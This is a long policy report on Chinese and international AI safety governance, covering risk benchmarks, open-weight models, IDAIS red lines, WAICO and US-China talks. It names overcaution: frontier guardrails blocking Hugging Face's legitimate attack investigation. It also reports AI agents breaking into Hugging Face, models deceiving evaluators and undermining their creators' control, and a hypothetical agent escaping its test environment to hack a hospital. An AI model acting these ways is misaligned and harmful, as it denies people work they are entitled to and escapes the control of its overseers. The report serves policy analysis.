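The platform uses benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score. Capability benchmarks measure skills that could cause harm, such as finding software flaws or correcting laboratory protocols. Safety benchmarks measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it into answering, and tells the truth. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with better safeguards. The 2025 report compared the highest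 index reached so far in each domain with the highest a year earlier.

| Domain | Rise in the highest risk index over a year | Other findings in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 25 to 40 |
| Biology | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols |
| Chemistry | 17% | 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
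| Loss of control | 50% | Four models scored above 80 on an honesty test; 30% scored below 50 |

These rises are in a measure that tracks the riskiest model tested so far, so it can only go up or stay level and would not show an improvement in the typical model. Some companies did improve: cyber, biological and chemical risk peaked early and then declined in models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, while biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan.

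OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four domains, and were the only families that always scored above 80 in a test against 31 methods of bypassing safeguards. So the best American models were safer than the leading Chinese ones by this measure. But Grok, from the American company xAI, showed a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk. Companies within each country differ too much for the results to support a simple ranking of China and the United States.

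Concordia AI wrote in May that the next report, covering the first quarter of 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One would expect this pattern if companies worked mainly on what users and regulators can see. Anyone can check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, but it is much harder to notice when a chatbot conceals its mistakes.

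Concordia reported the severalfold rise in August 2026, after launching version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. The rise is far larger than the 17–50% in the first report, but part of the difference could come from new tests or a new way of calculating the index, so the two sets of figures should not go on one graph without adjustment.

The index has other weaknesses. A weak model with no safeguards can get the same score as a very capable model with strong safeguards. The honesty test is only an indirect sign of loss of control, since a model that lies in a benchmark may still be unable to escape its overseers. Benchmarks also measure knowledge more easily than practical ability, particularly in biology and chemistry.

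The 2025 report found that open and proprietary models were generally similar in capability and safety, except in biology and among the most capable models, which were mostly proprietary. But the safety score has a more basic problem with open-weight models, because it credits them for safeguards that users can remove. A very capable open model that reliably refuses harmful requests would get a low risk index on release, but might deserve a much higher one as soon as someone uploaded a modified copy.

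### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights say that anyone can inspect the models, that defenders can adapt them, and that access does not depend on a few companies. Outside researchers can test an open model without the developer's permission and study what happens when they remove its safeguards, though nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its billions of weights.

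The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good example for the argument from defence. Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with American frontier models, but their guardrails blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. A request to analyse an attack can look like a request to carry one out, so strict safeguards will sometimes block requests from victims. Z.ai also claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

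All this supports giving defenders access, but a company can do that without giving everyone access, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic vet users. Z.ai objects that vetting lets a few closed-model companies decide who counts as a defender, and that volunteer maintainers of open-source software and small security teams need these tools too. Vetting does have this drawback, but a company could reduce it by approving a wider range of users.

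The main objections to open weights are that users can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall a model after its release. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman was not a neutral critic, since OpenAI sells closed models and its own agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

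Some early evidence was reassuring. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. But K3's overall score on that benchmark was 32%, according to CAISI, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 only weeks later. A reassuring result for one open model may not hold for the next, especially as AISI, the British institute, estimates that open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by only four to seven months.

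Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards, better preparation by society and new standards could make open models safer. These measures seem more promising against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. A software maintainer can use the same model as an attacker to find and patch a flaw, perhaps within hours, but a model that helps someone modify a virus does not give hospitals a vaccine as quickly. A sensible rule might therefore allow open release of fairly strong coding models and be much stricter about biological knowledge.

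Beijing has so far accepted the risks of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptably dangerous. Open models benefit China politically by bringing its technology into workflows around the world, and they may improve its image. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they help spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries, but suggests Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the risks. The proposed export rules would still give open releases almost automatic licences, so any stricter tier would have to come from a separate measure.

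### Published weights during a pause

A pause on training would leave every published model in use. The page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three versions that other people had trained further. The download count doesn't measure the number of users, but no government could find and delete all these copies. The licence is little obstacle to using the model, since only very large companies need authorisation, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

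People could also make the published models more dangerous during the pause. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. In a test with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. A pause that covered only new pre-training runs would have allowed this. Because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another group could have attempted something similar.

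Few groups could have matched Z.ai's result. The company needed so many training environments that it used AI agents to build them, and further training of a model with 753 billion parameters takes a large cluster of chips. A limit on post-training, like the one in the draft treaty, might catch an effort of that size, but it would miss a small group removing safeguards or adding a narrow skill, because that takes too little computing power to distinguish from ordinary use.

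A pause would therefore be more useful the earlier it began, since each new open release raises the level of ability that stays available during the pause. It would also need a rule about publishing model weights, or a developer could stop training and still release a stronger model finished before the deadline. Such a rule would affect Chinese companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which already keep their best models closed. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth, and open weights are one of the main ways those customers discover their models.

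## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese companies have promised little about when they would stop work on a dangerous model. Some of their executives and several of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further in statements they signed with Western colleagues. Most of these statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four professors started in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants warned of a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI.

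### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

Twenty-four people signed the second statement, 13 of them Chinese. The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five red lines:

- **Replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be able to copy itself, improve itself or build another of similar or greater ability unless people explicitly approve and help.
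- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

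Three of the five lines are hard to apply because they concern what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. Judging by OpenAI's Critical rating, GPT-6 Astra has arguably crossed the cyberattack line. OpenAI could reply that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and that "system" should mean the model together with its safeguards. The text does not settle which reading is right.

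To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold. Registration would let officials see the most advanced AI within their borders and restrict its distribution. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their regulations to have access to global markets. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

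The most demanding provision would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. IDAIS lists rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of how they could do this. Most development could continue if regulators accepted test results, but requiring proofs would probably halt frontier development, since nobody knows how to write one for a large model.

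### Venice, September 2024: checking the claims

Six months later, the group addressed how governments could check developers' claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes emergency preparedness agreements between national safety authorities, covering model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and tripwires (signs of danger that trigger an agreed response). It also recommends a "safety assurance framework" and international funds for verification research.

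Under the assurance framework, a model whose abilities stayed below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above that threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would need enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developer's claims. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment". That would amount to a training halt for one developer at a time, and someone other than the developer would decide when it ended, whereas the Shanghai framework of 2025 leaves this decision to the developer.

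The signatories hoped that verification methods would eventually let states check one another, including their declarations of large training runs. The methods they named were independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They presented all three as methods to develop and stress-test, so in 2024 they did not think a treaty could rely on them yet.

### Shanghai, July 2025: deception in existing models

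The fourth meeting dealt with AI systems that deceive people. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the meeting's three demands. Developers should have to provide safety assurance through evaluations, red teaming and monitoring before and after release. Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, and an international body should coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design.

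Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements described the risks as mostly in the future, whereas this one says that some systems already show the ability and propensity to undermine their creators' control. TC260 made a similar shift in its framework 14 months later.

Red lines on an AI system's actions are easier to verify than red lines on its abilities, because an inspector can look for evidence that the system copied itself or attacked a server. But that evidence appears only after the system has acted, which may be too late for the most severe risks.

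### The Chinese signatories

Twenty-five Chinese people signed at least one of the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The table lists their main posts at the time and shows which of them are known to have signed the 2026 London statement.

| Signatory | Post | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Turing Award winner | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London |
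| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor at Tsinghua; former president of Baidu | Beijing, Shanghai, London |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
| Xu Wei | Professor, Tsinghua | Shanghai |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist of Zhipu (Z.ai); professor, Tsinghua | Venice |
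| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of Zhipu | Beijing |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder of Stepfun | Shanghai |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| Edward Tian | Chairman of China Broadband Capital | Beijing |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, BAAI; professor, Peking University | Beijing |
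| Wang Zhongyuan | Director, BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Zeng Yi | Research director, Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a UN advisory body on AI | Beijing, Venice |
| Lu Chaochao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
| Yang Chao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
| Fu Jie | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai |
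| Pan Xudong | Associate professor, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Gao Qiqi | Professor of international relations, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute at CAICT | Shanghai |
| Hu Naying | Senior business executive at CAICT's AI institute | Shanghai |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive of Concordia AI | Shanghai |

Wei and Hu stand out because they are from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. Wei also chaired a working group of the industry alliance that launched the 2024 company safety pledges. The list includes nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or Moonshot, and nobody with a post at the CAC.

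### London and Singapore, 2026

The fifth Dialogue, in London in April 2026, was mainly about misuse. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed its declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories predicted that non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, with biological misuse "not far behind". The declaration mentions loss of control only towards the end, as one of the risks ahead.

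*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua University, 2026) recommends that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and put these in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. Defenders would get early access to a model so they could patch flaws. The signatories thought delays were especially important for open-weight models.

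The United States, China and other leading AI countries would each build their own capacity to test models and share information about threats. Governments may find this arrangement easier to accept than the international audit in the Beijing statement, since no foreigner would need access to a laboratory. But each side would have less reason to trust the other's results.

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 four months later looks much like what the London signatories recommended, including early access for selected partners. Two Zhipu executives had signed earlier Dialogue statements, so the company knew these ideas well, but it also had Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as an example to follow.

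The 2026 Singapore Consensus drew wider support and asked for less. It came out of a meeting the Singapore government organised in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Brian Tse and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, sat on the steering committee. Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed in a personal capacity, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

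The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, in 2025, divided research into assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them (Euronews, 2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a fourth area, society's resilience when prevention fails (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to verify oversight that developers have handed to other AI systems. Both would be useful to inspectors during a pause.

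Casper and Mindermann describe the Singapore text as "not a policy document". They argue that countries can agree on safety research because it benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. A pause would greatly disadvantage the leading developers, so support for the Singapore text is weak evidence that its contributors would accept one.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

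The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is much shorter and more drastic. The text, reproduced in plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), makes scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" the two conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition. It proposes no verification method and does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed this statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The Future of Life Institute also lists a Peng Zhang among the AI company executives who signed. He may be the Zhipu chief executive who signed in Beijing, but the name is common. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, so other Chinese experts may well have signed it.

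This is the only one of these texts that explicitly calls for a class of AI development to stop. Under the Beijing and Venice proposals, governments could stop systems that crossed a red line or lacked an approved safety case, while other training continued. The Shanghai demands could have the same effect if states enforced the red lines. The London statement supports delaying releases and preparing for attacks, and the Singapore text supports research. None of them proposes a general pause on training above a fixed amount of compute, so the Dialogues don't show that Chinese scientists support one.

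### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying are also leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States created their institutes in 2023, well-connected Chinese experts developed a body that could engage with them, and launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris.

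CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to favour one over the others. The members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the industry ministry. CCID's inclusion was a surprise because it had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services or to represent industrial development interests. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

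The British and American institutes are government organisations that test companies' models for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members test models, but Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that CnAISDA itself showed few signs of taking on that work. A foreign government could contact CnAISDA to discuss a Chinese training run, but CnAISDA has no known power to let anyone inspect the run.

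CnAISDA's link to the state became a little clearer that July, when Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's economic planning commission, said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that its members had founded it "with the support of the government". CnAISDA ran the conference's first plenary session on safety. Singer and colleagues had proposed the conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, based on how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

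The results were modest. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang's main messages were very similar to those of the year before. At the plenary, CAICT and other members released an update to the 2024 company pledges. The update added promises to take part in international dialogue and to prevent risks "in frontier fields", without specifying the risks. The number of signatories rose from 17 to 22.

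### From the scientists to the state

One reason to treat these scientists as a guide to official thinking is their access to officials. Xue Lan advises the State Council. After the Beijing meeting, participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS, which organised the meeting, though officials are usually polite to eminent guests. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The Shanghai Municipal Government's report of the meeting, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), described AI as a strategic priority for the city's development. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with officials on that trip, but the official reports do not mention which risks they discussed.

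Official texts have also come to resemble the scientists' statements. The closest match is on registration, which the Beijing signatories asked for in March 2024. That September, TC260 proposed registering AI systems above a certain threshold. But an American executive order had already used a compute threshold for reporting, so both groups could have taken the idea from it. Later editions of TC260's framework, including version 3.0, describe models deceiving evaluators and acquiring resources without permission, behaviors close to two of the Beijing red lines.

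Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in the July edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American advocacy group. But Chinese officials were using similar language before the Beijing red lines. An earlier 2026 edition quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Dialogues may have made this concern more precise, but they probably did not introduce it to the government.

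Xi's meaning is also uncertain. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of commentary from Stanford, calls the speech his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but finds no clear sign that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal seemed to favour a wider idea of human control that included preserving human judgement. A leader can want this kind of control without fearing that a model will deceive its developers.

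Another reason for caution is that China's lively academic debate has limited influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful and think the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leaders. Even so, they suspect that the government supports CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, China's leaders can support the scientists' diplomacy without intending to adopt their proposals at home.

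The signatories are also an unrepresentative sample of Chinese AI experts. They attended meetings about extreme risk, and some of them also signed other statements on AI risk. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Tang Jie and Brian Tse were among the first individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Six of the 25 people in the table held posts at Tsinghua. These statements therefore don't show that most Chinese AI researchers support red lines.

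A small group can still influence policy, and concern about loss of control is not limited to the signatories. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, is not on the Dialogue lists above. Three months later, he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. His warning is better evidence that the worry has spread than another signature from Yao would be, though it is not publicly known whether he raised it with the Politburo.

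Yao's signature on the superintelligence statement shows that a prominent Chinese scientist can publicly support a prohibition and keep his position. Tsinghua still described him as a dean in June 2026, when it publicised the London statement. The state evidently tolerates the view, but its published AI rules do not include the more demanding measures that he and the other signatories called for, such as international audits or independent approval before further training.

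## China's diplomacy on AI risk, at the United Nations and with the United States

The Chinese government has not taken up the scientists' stricter proposals in its main diplomatic texts either. It talks with most of the world about access to AI, and has founded an organisation in Shanghai largely for that purpose. Its talks with the United States, which lapsed in 2024 and restarted in 2026, cover accidents and military risks. Neither effort has produced a limit on the size of models anyone may train.

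### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. It is a short list of principles, with no signatories and no body to carry them out. On severe risk, it asks developers to make sure AI always remains under human control, and it asks governments to test AI systems, grade them by risk, and keep them away from terrorists and organised criminals. Because the initiative already included this language on human control, Xi's use of almost the same phrase in 2026 is weak evidence that his views have changed.

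The Initiative is firmer on the rights of developing countries. It states that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that China opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct that right. An equal right to develop AI does not strictly rule out a ceiling on training that applies to every country. But a government that has never had a frontier developer might reasonably feel that accepting a ceiling meant giving up its chance to catch up.

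China presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text published by Xinhua, calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Under one of its 13 points, on safety governance, countries should assess risks promptly, manage AI systems by category and grade, and share information about threats and emergency responses. Much of the rest is about innovation, infrastructure, data, standards, and helping developing countries build the capacity to use AI. The plan is more practical than the Initiative, but it still leaves each country to decide what to do about a dangerous model.

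Chinese scholars describe this emphasis openly. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), reviewed the year after the Action Plan and found that governments had turned towards development while security had "relatively weakened in emphasis". The finding is mostly about Western governments, and the paper notes that Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes. Its summary calls security risks a "bottom-line issue", but most of it is about computing power, languages, training and open-source models for poorer countries. The paper recommends clear red lines on security, though the summary names none.

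The same team, like Chinese diplomats, regards the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. The UN now has a 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. Yao Xu and colleagues describe the panel's job as scientific assessment and the Dialogue's as policy exchange and coordination. The panel might help governments agree on the evidence for a pause, but neither body can order one.

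### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day as the Action Plan. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Beijing was still preparing for the organization in June 2026, as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

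Besides China and Russia, the first signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026). The United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India are not among the 37 signatories. China is the only signatory with companies near the frontier, so an agreement among WAICO's members to stop large training runs would at present bind mainly Chinese companies.

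China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services and the promotion of safe, ethical AI among its aims. According to Interfax (2026), its functions include making technical standards more consistent, helping systems work together and encouraging open-source development. The Kazakh government's summary, reported by the legal news site Zakon.kz (2026), also mentions common approaches to governance and safe development, but "exclusively" for civilian purposes.

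That restriction would leave a gap in any pause run through WAICO, because a government could move a large training run into a military laboratory. WAICO's promotion of open source would also complicate a pause. None of the functions these governments and agencies describe includes inspecting laboratories or capping training runs. Shared standards could still be useful if members agreed on how to measure training compute or report incidents.

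Xi's speech the day after the signing was similarly balanced. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to the Greek technology magazine InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Alongside his call for human control, he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above everyone else's. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. His endorsement helps China answer the charge that WAICO rivals the UN.

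WAICO has a founding agreement but was not fully operational in November 2026. China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement, through its legislature's standing committee, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to the broadcaster Vesti (2026). The business site Klerk.ru (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two.

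### The talks with Washington

China's talks with the United States have been smaller than its diplomacy at the United Nations but more relevant to a pause, because the two countries have most of the leading developers. The table separates what both governments announced from what only one reported.

| Step | Agreed by both | Reported by one side | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To hold a meeting on AI | Each side's complaints about the other | One meeting |
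| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | | No public means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | US: "protocols" against proliferation, with talks in four to eight weeks | AI discussed at trade talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | US: both will say "super intelligence" | No start date for the channel |
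| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Nothing new | US: an exchange of testing practices is expected | No exchange reported |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | No joint text on AI published | US: humans in military decisions | Nothing reported |

The Biden administration had to push for the first talks. Julian Gewirtz, then a senior White House official for China, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first showed little interest, partly because it was unhappy about American export controls. He thinks it agreed when it realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. At the talks in Geneva, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions and said the UN should be the main channel. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

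Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with this result. The affirmation is the only clear commitment on AI that the two governments have made together, and it was fairly easy to make, since neither appears to have wanted AI to control that decision. It still allows AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would like the two countries to agree on red lines for AI within those systems and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

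### Beijing, May 2026

The formal talks then stopped for two years. According to Gewirtz, senior Trump administration officials mocked AI safety until Anthropic began to brief them on its Mythos model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out, but later worried that American companies would have powerful cyber tools while Chinese telecoms and logistics remained exposed. Both governments therefore had a reason to talk, whether or not they believed AI could cause human extinction.

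Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but did not say what the dialogue would cover. According to AI Safety in China, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

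Taken literally, Bessent's aim is awkward for China, because publishing a model's weights lets any non-state actor with enough storage download them. The Chinese announcement does not accept that aim. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader "race to the top" on safety, in which he said the two sides would check the brakes before setting off.

Chinese specialists mostly wanted limited cooperation. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wanted reciprocity, and wrote that China would not accept a place in risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined by itself. She also opposed a closed club of technological powers. By contrast, an essay from the China Institutes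 of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent state-linked think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the rest of the world towards effective governance. China's two diplomatic tracks could conflict here. A pause negotiated by two governments is much simpler than one that 38 members of WAICO help to write, but the members might see a two-government pause as the powerful protecting their lead.

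At least some advisers on the American side also had modest hopes. Before the summit, Matt Sheehan, who has co-written work on China's view of AI risks, told ChinaTalk that he had very low expectations for a grand bargain or a hotline. He preferred technical talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities, and argued that better testing in Chinese laboratories would make the United States safer too. Knowing how to test for an ability can help a developer build it, but he thought the two sides could share fairly high-level information without giving much away.

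Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, so by mid-July at the latest. China did not confirm this. The clearest later sign of government talks on AI is from 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), despite its title, mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. Other meetings may have gone unreported, but trade negotiators seem to have handled AI for most of the summer.

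### Washington, September 2026

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and the White House published the results late that night. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a separate "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

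The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House said they had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, but Beijing did not adopt it.

The American name for the dialogue could mislead anyone looking for signs of a pause. The White House text uses "super intelligence" to mean roughly what everyone else calls AI, not the far more capable systems that the 2025 statement would prohibit. The two presidents have not opened talks on whether to build those systems.

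Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

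### How the incident channel might work

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and shuts down its computers. Nobody in the American government ordered this, and at first nobody at the company knows about it.

Most of the specialists who spoke to VOA would probably want this reported. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent had only copied a few files from a Chinese website, Triolo's test would still cover it, but Chan's probably would not. The two governments have not said which they prefer. Arab48 (2026),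 a Palestinian news site, reports that Bessent's team had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups before the summit, but the White House text does not define an incident.

The company would then have to tell its own government. Triolo points out that both countries first need rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying the other government. California's law requires developers to report incidents to state officials, who do not run foreign policy. A Chinese company in the same position would have only general cybersecurity law to go by.

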